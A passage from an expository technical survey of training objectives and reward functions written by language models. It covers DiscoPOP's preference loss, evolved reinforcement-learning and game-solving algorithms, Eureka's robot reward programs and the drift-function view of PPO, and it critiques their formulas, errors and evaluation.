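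GPT-4's written reasons for each loss may not be reliable explanations. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, wrote that they show "an intelligent thought and composition process". But in the published log of one run, GPT-4 wrote that a mix of two losses had slightly outperformed DPO, when the mix had scored 7.74 against DPO's 7.89.

GPT-4 made a worse mistake when it tried label smoothing, which the previous section described. Its code trained the same quantity, $\sigma(\beta\rho)$, towards both 0.9 and 0. The two targets average 0.45, so the loss is lowest at $\rho \approx -4$, where the model has shifted towards the rejected answers. The score fell to 6.43. GPT-4 concluded that label smoothing might not suit preference training, but the fault was in its code.

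The losses' names can also be misleading. The loss with the highest search score is called "dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss" (DBAQL), but its code calculates an adaptive quantile and never uses it.

### The formula

DiscoPOP blends the DPO loss with an exponential loss:

$$f = \left(1-\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{\beta\rho}{\tau}\right)\right)\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\right) + \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{\beta\rho}{\tau}\right)e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

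When $\rho$ is very negative, nearly all the weight is on the DPO loss. When $\rho$ is very positive, nearly all of it is on the exponential. (Lu and colleagues print the formula four times, twice with a sign error. This version matches GPT-4's code.)

At $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in the search, $\beta\rho/\tau$ equals $\rho$. The next table gives new calculations from the formula at that setting.

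| $\rho$ | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −5 | 0.826 | 0.829 |
| −2.37 | 0.754 | 0.786 (local minimum) |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.44 | 0.658 | 0.878 (local maximum) |
| 5 | 0.576 | 0.777 |
| 20 | 0.313 | 0.368 |

DPO's loss falls throughout the table as $\rho$ increases. DiscoPOP's loss falls, rises between $\rho = -2.37$ and $\rho = 1.44$, and then falls again. It rises because the weights change with $\rho$. At $\rho = 0$ the exponential loss is 1 and the DPO loss is 0.693, so shifting weight from the DPO loss to the exponential loss increases the total, even though both losses are falling.

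The slope at the start confirms this. The shift in weights contributes $0.25 \times (1 - 0.693) = +0.077$ and the two falling losses contribute $-0.0375$, for a total of about $+0.039$. DPO's slope at the same point is $-0.025$. Training moves against the slope, so DiscoPOP first pushes the model towards the rejected answer on every pair, about one and a half times as strongly as DPO pushes it towards the chosen one.

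Lu and colleagues write that the loss has "negative gradients" at the start. The gradient usually means the derivative of the loss with respect to $\rho$, which is positive there. Their gradient plot is labeled $f'(\rho)$, the same derivative. The phrase is correct only if it refers to the direction in which training moves $\rho$.

If each pair were trained alone in small steps, $\rho$ would settle at −2.37, where the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one are about a tenth of their starting value. In practice, all pairs share one network and training steps are noisy, so an update for one pair can carry another over the hump. The hump is also small for a long text, because a $\rho$ of 1.44 spread over 200 words is a change of under 1% per word.

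### The best search score did not carry over

The published list includes seven of GPT-4's losses, all of which beat DPO on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues then tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another version of GPT-4 compares two models' answers to a different set of questions. The table shows the share of comparisons won, plus or minus one standard error. The last column is adjusted for answer length because this kind of judge tends to favour long answers.

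| Loss | MT-Bench (search score) | Wins against GPT-4 | Wins against the starting model, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% ± 0.9 | 54.4% ± 0.4 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% ± 1.0 | 64.1% ± 0.3 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.3% ± 0.9 | 57.5% ± 0.3 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% ± 1.0 | 65.2% ± 0.3 |
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2% ± 1.0 | 63.3% ± 0.3 |
| DPO (Hugging Face's model) | 7.810 | 12.0% ± 1.0 | 59.9% ± 0.4 |

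DBAQL came first in the search but did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, by nine points in the last column. Across all seven losses, the rank correlation between the search score and wins against GPT-4 is only 0.32.

The search score was probably too noisy to tell good losses apart. The last two rows show two models trained with the same loss and essentially the same recipe, one by Lu and colleagues and one by the company Hugging Face. Their MT-Bench scores differ by 0.08, almost as much as DBAQL's 0.09 lead over DPO. With about 100 candidates to pick from, the search probably overfitted to the search score by picking a loss that did well by chance.

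DiscoPOP's lead over DPO is modest. It won 13.2% of comparisons against GPT-4, while DPO won 11.2%, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors if the two errors are independent. Its 1.8-point lead in the last column is large compared with the reported standard errors, but those reflect only the choice of questions, and the two DPO models differ by 3.5 points there.

On a second task, summarising forum posts, DPO was slightly ahead of DiscoPOP on three of four measures. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in 88.3% (± 1.1) of comparisons, and DiscoPOP's did so in 87.6% (± 1.1).

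DiscoPOP had also ranked only sixth of the seven in the search. Lu and colleagues chose it because it did consistently well on the later tests and had an unusual shape. That was sensible, but because the later tests influenced the choice, they are no longer fully held-out for DiscoPOP. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, a later paper that shares an author with DiscoPOP, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues describe testing such losses on language models as noisy and prohibitively expensive, so they compare losses on simulated control tasks instead.

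### Possible reasons why it works

Lu and colleagues suggest that a good loss may need to blend DPO's logistic loss with the exponential loss, and possibly to be non-convex, which here means having a dip and a hump. But blending alone does not seem to be enough. CELL, another of GPT-4's losses, is a fixed half-and-half blend of the same two losses and has no hump. It did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval and nearly eight points worse than DiscoPOP in the last column. DiscoPOP's changing weights therefore seem to matter, although one training run per loss is weak evidence.

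Lu and colleagues also suggest that the dip catches pairs with noisy or wrong labels. They tested this by training GPT-2, a small model, to write positive film reviews, using pairs of reviews that a separate classifier had scored for positivity. Only 1.35% of training pairs lay on the rising stretch between the dip and the hump. The two reviews in those pairs differed in score by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.90 for all other pairs, so they were more closely matched, as the suggestion predicts.

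The rest of the table makes this less convincing. It lists an average difference of 1.14 for the 92.43% of pairs above the hump and 4.09 for the 6.22% below the dip. Those figures would produce an overall average of 1.32, but the table lists 3.86. Swapping the two averages gives 3.86, so they are probably in the wrong rows. If so, the pairs below the dip were also close calls, with an average difference of 1.14. Close calls would then be common wherever the model fails to learn the rater's choice, whether or not the loss has a dip there.

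PADLL, which GPT-4 wrote in the run with the faulty label smoothing, offers some support for the noisy-label idea. PADLL is the DPO loss multiplied by 0.9, or by 0.45 when $\rho$ is below zero, so a model that has moved towards the rejected answer in a pair learns half as much from that pair. DiscoPOP has a similar effect because such pairs can settle in the dip, and both losses did well on AlpacaEval. The model trained with DiscoPOP was also the least accurate of four at ranking held-out preference pairs, as one would expect if the loss leaves some pairs unlearned. Training on data with a known share of reversed labels would test the idea directly, but Lu and colleagues do not report doing this.

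Other researchers have taken opposite views of this shape. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which appeared a month after DiscoPOP, proposes a general family of preference losses that excludes any with more than one valley as "nonsensical". DiscoPOP has a valley at −2.37 and then falls towards zero as $\rho$ grows, so this family would exclude it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites the losses of Lu and colleagues as evidence that non-convex losses can work. This precedent helps motivate a different loss, which the researchers derived from theory, but it does not explain DiscoPOP.

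### Failure at other values of β

Developers adjust $\beta$ to control how far a model may move from its starting point, so a preference loss should work over a range of $\beta$ values. In GPT-4's code, the weight on each part depended on $\rho$ but not on $\beta$, so the shape of the loss changed with $\beta$. Lu and colleagues rewrote the formula with $\tau$ to prevent this. The two versions are identical at $\beta = 0.05$. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* later described DiscoPOP as written "entirely" by a language model, which is slightly too strong because Lu and colleagues changed the formula.

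Lu and colleagues tried the rewritten loss on the film-review task with nine values of $\beta$. The model trained normally with values between 0.025 and 1, and at low values in that range it gave more positive reviews than DPO for the same KL divergence. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, although its training data favoured positive ones. At 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and the model's outputs were no longer valid numbers. They think these failures probably occurred because the search had used only 0.05.

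The formula suggests a cause for the first failure. In the rewritten version, the hump is always at $\beta\rho = 0.072$. At $\beta = 0.05$ that means $\rho = 1.44$, so the odds of the chosen answer have to rise about fourfold before the loss starts to help. At $\beta = 0.01$ it means $\rho = 7.2$, a rise of about 1,300 times, so many more pairs stay trapped. Lu and colleagues also suspect that the dip causes this failure. In GPT-4's original code, the hump at $\beta = 0.01$ would be near $\rho = 3.3$, a rise of less than 30 times, so the rewriting probably made the failure more likely.

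*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* suggests that a very steep slope near the hump causes the collapse at high $\beta$, and proposes capping the size of each training step. Another possible cause is numerical overflow. When $\beta\rho$ is below about −89, the exponential $e^{-\beta\rho}$ is too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic, and the formula then multiplies infinity by a weight that has rounded to zero, which has no valid result. This happens at $\rho = -36$ with $\beta = 2.5$, but would take $\rho$ near −1,800 with $\beta = 0.05$. Capping the steps would not repair the invalid result. Nobody seems to have tested which cause is right.

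Both explanations use only the published formula, so a careful reader could have foreseen the problem, which is an advantage of a readable loss. But the search did not reveal it, because every candidate used the same $\beta$.

### Learning rules for agents

Researchers later used language models to write larger parts of the training process. In *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?* (2025), a language model wrote algorithms for merging several trained models into one, and the best algorithm beat human-designed methods by 4.3% on a set of school mathematics problems.

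Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) searched for complete reinforcement-learning update rules in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. These rules are programs that turn an agent's experience into a loss and any extra networks the loss needs. Their method extends an earlier system that evolved reward functions, a use of language models that the next section covers with Eureka as its example. The language model either rewrites one major part of a rule or combines two rules. To encourage new ideas, the prompt bans the standard approaches, including value functions, which estimate how much reward an agent can expect from a given situation.

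Each candidate went through 25 training runs, five on each of five simulated tasks. GPT-5.2's best rules reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 out of 1. Claude 4.5 Opus's best rules reached only 0.37 to 0.47, so the researchers left them out of the later tests. The researchers then tuned the constants in GPT-5.2's two best rules, CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP, and compared them with standard methods on those five tasks and five new ones. The table shows some of the results, with higher scores being better.

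| Task | Part of the search? | Best standard method | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −62 | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 248 | 220 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |

The results are mixed, but the large lead on Swimmer shows that the rules can work outside the search tasks. However, the scores come from a fitness measure that took an agent's best performance at any point in training, so later drops did not lower them. Agents trained with the evolved rules often did get worse before training ended.

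A person can follow how CG-FPD works. It trains a network to predict the results of actions, simulates many short sequences of actions, and scores them. It repeatedly samples new sequences close to the best ones, then trains the agent to copy a weighted average of their first actions. The full loss is harder to follow because it adds several terms for smoothness, diversity and stability.

The ban on known methods was only partly effective. The prompt prohibits the cross-entropy method and imitation learning by name, but the repeated sampling is the cross-entropy method (an optimisation procedure unrelated to the cross-entropy loss), and copying the result is a form of imitation learning. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the discovered rules recombine existing mechanisms and are not fundamentally new.

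They tested one explanation by adding a small value estimate to CG-FPD's planning and comparing results on three tasks. Peak scores fell on all three (from 241 to 195 on a lunar-landing task), but the results varied less between runs. They infer that a value estimate steadies the planning but also restricts it. They don't report removing the other parts one at a time, so it remains unclear which of them are necessary.

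### Game-playing algorithms and their unnecessary parts

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) did remove parts one at a time. They used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models, to improve algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. They measured fitness by exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply. It is zero when no player can gain.

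The starting point was counterfactual regret minimisation. For each action in each situation, this algorithm keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then plays actions with positive regret more often, repeats the process many times, and returns an average of the strategies it has used.

AlphaEvolve rewrote the three steps that update the regrets, choose the next strategy and compute the average. The search used four games. The evolved algorithm, VAD-CFR, was then compared with human-designed algorithms on 18 games, 14 of which were not used in the search, and had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18. Its code is long but well commented, and contains more than a dozen constants.

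The next table shows the factor by which typical exploitability changed when the researchers removed a part. A factor of 2 means that exploitability doubled. The factors are converted from the researchers' logarithmic scores.

| Part removed | Four search games | Fourteen other games |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for volatile regrets | × 7 | × 1.07 |
| 10% boost to positive regrets | × 9 | × 1.6 |
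| Prediction of the next regrets | × 11 million | × 8 |
| Fast forgetting of negative regrets | × 16,000 | × 12 |
| Leaving the first 500 rounds out of the average | × 180,000 | × 100 |

The volatility adjustment, which gave the algorithm its name, mattered on the games used in the search but hardly at all on others. This is another case of overfitting to the search score, but here the researchers could trace it to particular lines of code. They kept the last three parts, dropped the rest, and called the simpler algorithm WOP-CFR. Its exploitability was about six times as high as VAD-CFR's on the search games but 24% lower on the others.

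The three remaining parts have plausible explanations. Early strategies are poor, so leaving them out should improve the average. Starting the average at round 500 suits the search, in which every run lasted 1,000 rounds, but a run that stopped at round 400 would have no average to return. As with $\beta$ in DiscoPOP, the algorithm depends on a condition that was fixed during the search.

Li, Schultz and colleagues are right that old negative regret is forgotten quickly, but their explanation needs a correction. They write that the multiplier on this regret "rapidly decays toward zero". By their formula, $t^{-0.1}/(t^{-0.1}+1)$, it is 0.5 in round 1 and still 0.33 in round 1,000. Forgetting is fast because the multiplication happens every round, and ten halvings leave only about a thousandth of the original regret.

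They also evolved a second algorithm, SHOR-PSRO, which builds up a pool of strategies and decides how often to use each one. One feature gives extra weight to whichever single strategy is currently doing best. Removing it made little difference on the search games and slightly improved results on the others, although its purpose, according to the code comments the language model wrote, is to find strong strategies faster.

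Li, Schultz and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work, including DiscoPOP, in which researchers published the search's output without simplifying it. Their method still relies on people to judge which parts to keep. They ran only one search for each algorithm, so another search might have led them to different essential parts.

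## Eureka: robot rewards that disagree with human-written ones

In Eureka, GPT-4 writes reward functions for simulated robots, then revises them based on training results. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that these rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks. In a comparison on nine of the tasks, most of GPT-4's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that correlated negatively did much better than the human ones. The rewards are short programs with comments, so a programmer can read them easily, but some of the comments are wrong.

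### The reward design problem

Engineers can usually test whether a robot has done its job, but the test often makes a poor reward. If a robot gets 1 point for putting a block in a bucket and 0 otherwise, an untrained robot almost never scores, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, trained a pair of simulated hands on ten tasks. The average success rate was 1.4% with success as the only reward and 79% with rewards found by Eureka's method.

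The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which engineers add rewards for progress, such as moving the hand closer to the block. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes shaping as a way to speed up learning or steer behaviour without substantially changing which policy is best. But careless shaping can change the best policy. If a robot earns points for every second it is near the block, it may score highest by hovering there forever.

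The reward design problem is to find the reward function that trains the policy with the highest score on a separate fitness measure. Ma and colleagues take this definition from Singh, Lewis and Barto, who found that the best reward in the food-and-water world penalised thirst even though fitness counted only eating. The definition does not require the reward to resemble the fitness measure or what a person would write.

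### How GPT-4 writes and revises a reward

GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can sense, but no example rewards. It writes 16 reward programs. Eureka trains a policy on each program that runs, then scores the policy on the fitness measure. GPT-4 then receives the best program with a text summary of its training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of up to 400 programs per task.

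The summary lists how each term of the reward changed during training, alongside the fitness score. It comes with general advice, such as rescaling, rewriting or dropping a term that hardly changes. When Ma and colleagues left out the values of the separate terms, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

One published example is a humanoid that should run as fast as possible. GPT-4's second-round program rewarded the exponential of the robot's speed plus the exponential of its torso height. During training the speed term rose from 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 noted that the height term had little effect and changed the scaling. It also added a penalty for effort. With the constants filled in, the core of the new program is

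```python
velocity_reward = torch.exp(forward_velocity / 5.0)
posture_reward = torch.exp(torso_height / 10.0)
energy_reward = -torch.exp(action_energy / 5.0)
total_reward = velocity_reward + posture_reward + energy_reward
```

At 5 metres per second, increasing speed by a small fraction of a metre per second had added about 45 times as much reward as increasing height by the same fraction of a metre. The new constants cut that ratio to about 5, which is consistent with GPT-4's stated reason for the change. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

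### Results on 29 tasks

The 29 tasks cover ten kinds of simulated robot, and 20 of the tasks need two hands. Ma and colleagues claim that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, but this figure appears to include ties. They write that Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine general tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%.

The average gain of 52% also needs some explanation. The underlying score is

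$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

where each word stands for the fitness reached with that reward, and "Sparse" means training on the fitness measure itself. A score of 1 usually means that Eureka did as well as the human reward. Because a few scores were extremely high, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. One reward for opening a drawer scored 11.98. Success on that task counts as 1 and failure as 0, so such a score is possible only if the human reward and the bare fitness measure gave success rates within about 8 percentage points of each other. The human reward was therefore hardly better than no shaping at all, or was even worse.

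Eureka had an advantage in this comparison because it could choose from hundreds of programs using the same measure as the reported results, whereas the human baseline was a single published program per task. Ma and colleagues did, however, retrain the winning programs five times. The human rewards also had an advantage, because the training settings had been tuned for them.

Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka with Language to Rewards, an earlier method in which a language model fills in a template. They built the template partly from pieces of the human rewards, but Language to Rewards still did far worse than Eureka on the harder tasks. It tried only 80 programs per task, but Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when it had also tried 80.

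Some improvements over human rewards are ordinary. Training on the human reward for pouring from a kettle gave a success rate of 11%. Starting from that reward, GPT-4 kept the same variables but increased the importance of bringing the spout to the bucket, relative to holding the handles, roughly 20-fold, and success rose to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

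### How far the rewards differ from human ones

GPT-4 might only have reworded familiar rewards, since two programs can look different and still calculate nearly the same thing. To check this, Ma and colleagues calculated both the Eureka reward and the human reward at every step of a training run that used the Eureka reward, then computed the Pearson correlation between them. The correlation is 1 if the two rewards rise and fall in proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises.

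Most of the Eureka rewards correlated weakly with the human ones and outperformed them. The average correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks with more variables. Ma and colleagues think human rewards are further from optimal on such tasks, leaving more room for a different reward to do better. The kettle example fits this idea, but the correlations alone don't test it.

The two rewards can also favour the same behaviour even when their correlation is low. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from a charger, moves quickly at first and then slows down. Reward A is the negative of its remaining distance to the charger, and reward B is the distance it covered in the latest step.

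| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance left | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward A | −6 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between A and B over these steps is −0.93. But reinforcement learning maximises the total over a whole run, usually with each later step multiplied by another factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. If the run continues indefinitely, the totals obey

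$$\text{total}_B = 10 + (1-\gamma)\,\text{total}_A$$

so any policy that does better on A also does better on B. The two rewards have exactly the same goal and differ only in when they deliver the points. Reward B gives an immediate signal for each useful movement, which can make it easier to learn from.

### Two rewards with a negative correlation

The drawer reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward, but its purpose is easy to see from the code. Two terms reward the robot for getting its gripper and fingers near the handle, and neither can exceed 1. The third is $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open in metres, so opening the drawer outweighs everything else, as the task requires. This term is 1 when the drawer is closed, 55 at 20 cm and about 2,440 at 39 cm, beyond which the fitness measure counts a success.

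The steep exponential also lowers the correlation by itself. For openings spread evenly between 0 and 39 cm, the correlation between $x$ and $e^{20x}$ is only 0.76, although the two always rise together. But the exponential can't make the correlation negative, and nothing in the program explains why it was.

The other published example is stranger. A five-fingered hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and GPT-4's reward scored 1.45 with a correlation of −0.26. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, and every orientation has two such descriptions with opposite signs. The program multiplies the object's numbers by the target's and adds up the results. The sum, $q$, is 1 or −1 when the orientations match, and 0 when the object is half a turn away. The reward for rotation is then

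$$e^{-0.5\,\min(q,\;1-q)}$$

A comment in the code says the minimum keeps the value between 0 and 1, but the value ranges from −1 to 0.5.

| Turn still needed | $q$ | Rotation reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 1.28 |
| None | −1 | 1.65 |

A perfect match can thus earn no more than an object facing the opposite way. The reward still works as a guide, because it rises towards a match from almost any starting point, though sometimes by the longer way round. (This assumes that the simulator doesn't flip the signs during a turn.)

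The finger terms have a similar flaw. A fingertip 9 cm from the object's centre contributes 0.41, and one 11 cm away contributes 1. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies unless all fingertips are within 10 cm, but it is too small to fix this. With the object on target at $q = -1$, fingertips 5 cm away give a total reward of 1.00, and fingertips more than 10 cm away give 1.15.

A careful reader can find the mistakes but can't tell from the program why it trains a better policy than the human reward does. Perhaps a hand that opens too far drops the object and loses later rewards. Ma and colleagues present the negatively correlated rewards as evidence that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition. In this case, training seems more likely to have succeeded despite errors in the code.

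### When disagreement would be a warning sign

Adding up both rewards over complete runs of many different policies would be a better test than comparing them at single steps. If the totals rank the policies differently, the two rewards favour different behaviour, though the human reward might be the worse one. It would be more worrying if the machine-written reward kept rising during training while the fitness score fell, since that is overoptimisation.

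Disagreement also matters when the human reward includes something that people want but the fitness measure leaves out. For example, engineers often penalise jerky movement or heavy use of the motors. If the fitness measure counts only speed, nothing in the search favours keeping those penalties, and dropping them may improve the score. The correlation with the human reward would then fall because these safety terms were missing, but people could not tell that from the fitness score.

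Eureka depends on people to supply a fitness measure, which stayed fixed in the main experiments and was forward speed for the humanoid. Ma and colleagues tested what this measure missed by replacing the automatic summaries with comments from a person who watched the robot. GPT-4 wrote one reward program per round. The first program made the robot move in squat jumps, the second made it waddle like a duck, and the third made it hop on one foot. The fourth dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

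Twenty students not involved in the research then compared videos of the resulting runner and the best runner from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, although it was a bit slower. The study was small and compared only one pair of runners, but it shows that speed was only a proxy for good running.

The feedback programs contain mistakes too. According to its comment, one term penalises the robot for having both feet off the ground. But it reads columns 54 and 55 of the robot's observations, and the code that builds the observations shows that these hold the forces on two joints. Another term, meant to reward alternating legs, reads the first two joints in the list, which are both in the abdomen in another simulator's version of the humanoid. The legs did start to alternate after GPT-4 added these terms, but the cause may have been something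 else, such as a new reward for an upright torso.

### Safety terms and real robots

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) added safety requirements to the prompt in a follow-up method, *DrEureka*. They explain that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, which steers the search away from rewards with safety terms. They told GPT-4 that a four-legged robot should keep its torso steady at a height of 34 cm, move its legs smoothly and avoid its joints' limits. GPT-4 also chose ranges for domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties during training so that the policy can cope with the real world.

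They then tested the policies on a real robot, with a target speed of 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Domain randomisation | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | None | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4 | 1.66 (average of 16 policies) |
| Human-written | Chosen by people | 1.32 |

The first two rows differ in the reward, so the safety instructions seem to have enabled the robot to walk. Without them it couldn't, and this failure was not apparent from its good score in simulation.

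The second task was to turn a cube in a robot hand. DrEureka's policies turned the cube further on average than the human-designed policy (4.67 radians against 3.24), but they sometimes dropped it, and the human-designed policy never did. DrEureka also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing human-written reward for comparison.

Researchers have since applied the approach more widely. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model designs increasingly difficult environments for parkour training and the learned skills transfer to a real robot. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves reward code for robot navigation and cites interpretability as one reason for using code. The errors in Eureka's programs are a reason to be cautious about how interpretable such code is.

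*Beyond Scripted Search* makes the search more efficient with ARBO, a method in which a language-model agent can look up every earlier program and its results, including failures. ARBO reached 92% success on the ten two-handed tasks, compared with 79% for Eureka with the same number of candidates. Li and colleagues note that the agent works only from text and numbers, so it can fail to notice when a policy scores well by moving unnaturally.

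### Checking behaviour on video

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) addressed that problem by having GPT-5 assess videos of the trained robot. One task required a humanoid robot to walk up to a package and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package. The one trained with the benchmark's human-written reward followed the instructions no better.

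Their own method also went wrong at first, with the robot delivering the package every time but leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 identified this from the video and changed the reward so that forward movement counted only while both hands touched the package. A second model, GPT-4.1, rated how well the robot followed the instructions, and that rating rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1. Across four humanoid tasks, their method's average rating was 0.70 and Eureka's was 0.47, though Eureka had a slightly higher success rate.

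Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, combined video feedback with a record of earlier attempts. They asked for particular gaits, such as a canter, and used simulator data to measure whether the feet touched the ground in the right pattern. For the canter, their method scored 70.5% and Eureka scored 0.8%. For a trot, their method scored 86.8% and Eureka scored 79.6%. Their trot also worked on a real four-legged robot, which kept a steadier rhythm than with either of two existing controllers.

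The evidence from people was weaker. Human judges preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51% to 63% of comparisons across tasks, and 51% is close to chance. The video models that rated the final policies were sometimes plainly wrong. They rated one rival method's trot 3.94 out of 5, although that trot scored 0.0% on the simulator's measure. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings can't establish on their own that a robot is moving its legs correctly.

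## Learnt Policy Optimisation: a neural objective rewritten as a formula

Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), found by automated search in 2022, is a small neural network that forms part of the objective for training reinforcement-learning agents. The researchers plotted its output, picked out two features, and wrote a formula that reproduces them. They named the formula Discovered Policy Optimisation, and it trains simulated robots about as well as LPO does. This approach worked partly because the network's output depends on only two quantities. Later attempts to turn more complicated learned rules into formulas mostly failed.

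### How PPO limits each update

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that LPO modifies. In each round of training, the agent acts for a while with its current policy. The program then estimates the advantage $A$ of each action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that situation. Finally, it adjusts the policy in several small steps, so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

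These estimates describe the policy that collected the data, so they become unreliable if the policy changes too much. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $r$ of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and $\epsilon$ is usually about 0.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 50%. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 60%. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops rising once the probability has fallen to 40%. The minimum matters when a step goes the wrong way. If the probability of a bad action has risen to 70%, the unclipped term applies, and training still pushes it back down.

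Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same clipped objective as background for training language models.

### Mirror Learning

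PPO began as a rough approximation to methods that strictly limit the size of each update, but in practice it often exceeds those limits. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, gave it a different justification. In their framework, each round picks the policy that maximises

$$\text{expected advantage} - \text{expected drift}$$

The drift is a penalty for changing the policy. It can be almost any function that meets three conditions:

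- It is never negative.
- It is zero when the policy has not changed.
- Its slope is also zero at that point.

Kuba and colleagues prove that with any such drift, the agent's expected total reward never falls from one round to the next and eventually reaches the best possible value. The first two conditions prevent a decline. The old policy scores exactly zero, so the best new policy scores at least zero, which means its expected advantage is at least as large as its drift.

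The third condition stops training from getting stuck. Suppose that moving the policy by $x$ in some direction gains $0.1x$. A penalty of $0.2x$ would outweigh the gain from any move, so the policy would stay where it is. If the penalty is instead $0.2x^2$, which is flat at zero, the best move is $x = 0.25$.

PPO fits this template. Its objective equals $rA$ minus the drift

$$\text{ReLU}\big((r - \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon))\,A\big)$$

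where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This drift is zero whenever $r$ is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, so it meets all three conditions.

The guarantee applies only if each round finds the exact maximum, whereas real training takes a few steps using noisy estimates. Kuba and colleagues checked the theory only on three toy problems, with one run for each algorithm. A drift of zero everywhere also meets the conditions, but it leaves the objective without any limit, and that version scored worse than a random policy in Schulman and colleagues' test.

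Kuba and colleagues also use the theory to explain why a PPO variant with an adjustable KL-divergence penalty did badly, arguing that the jumps in the penalty's weight break the theory's conditions. But in Schulman and colleagues' results, this variant scored up to 0.74, while a fixed penalty, which meets the conditions, scored no more than 0.72. The theory is therefore a poor guide to which drift will work best. It is more useful for defining a search space, and *SeeUPO* (2026) still bases convergence guarantees for language-model agents on it.

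### Searching for a drift function

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched for a better drift. Their candidate was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units and about 1,150 weights. Its eight inputs, such as $(1-r)A$ and $\log(r)^2$, were all calculated from $r$ and $A$.

They designed the network so that every candidate would meet the conditions. All eight inputs are zero when $r = 1$, and the network has no constant terms, so its output is also zero there. A final step subtracts a tiny constant and replaces negative results with zero, which makes the function non-negative and flat around $r = 1$.

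The outer loop used evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to the network's weights, trains an agent with each noisy version, and moves the weights towards the versions that did better. Fitness was the agent's total reward at the end of training. The search trained 32 agents in each of 672 generations, about 21,500 in all, on a four-legged robot called Ant in the Brax simulator.

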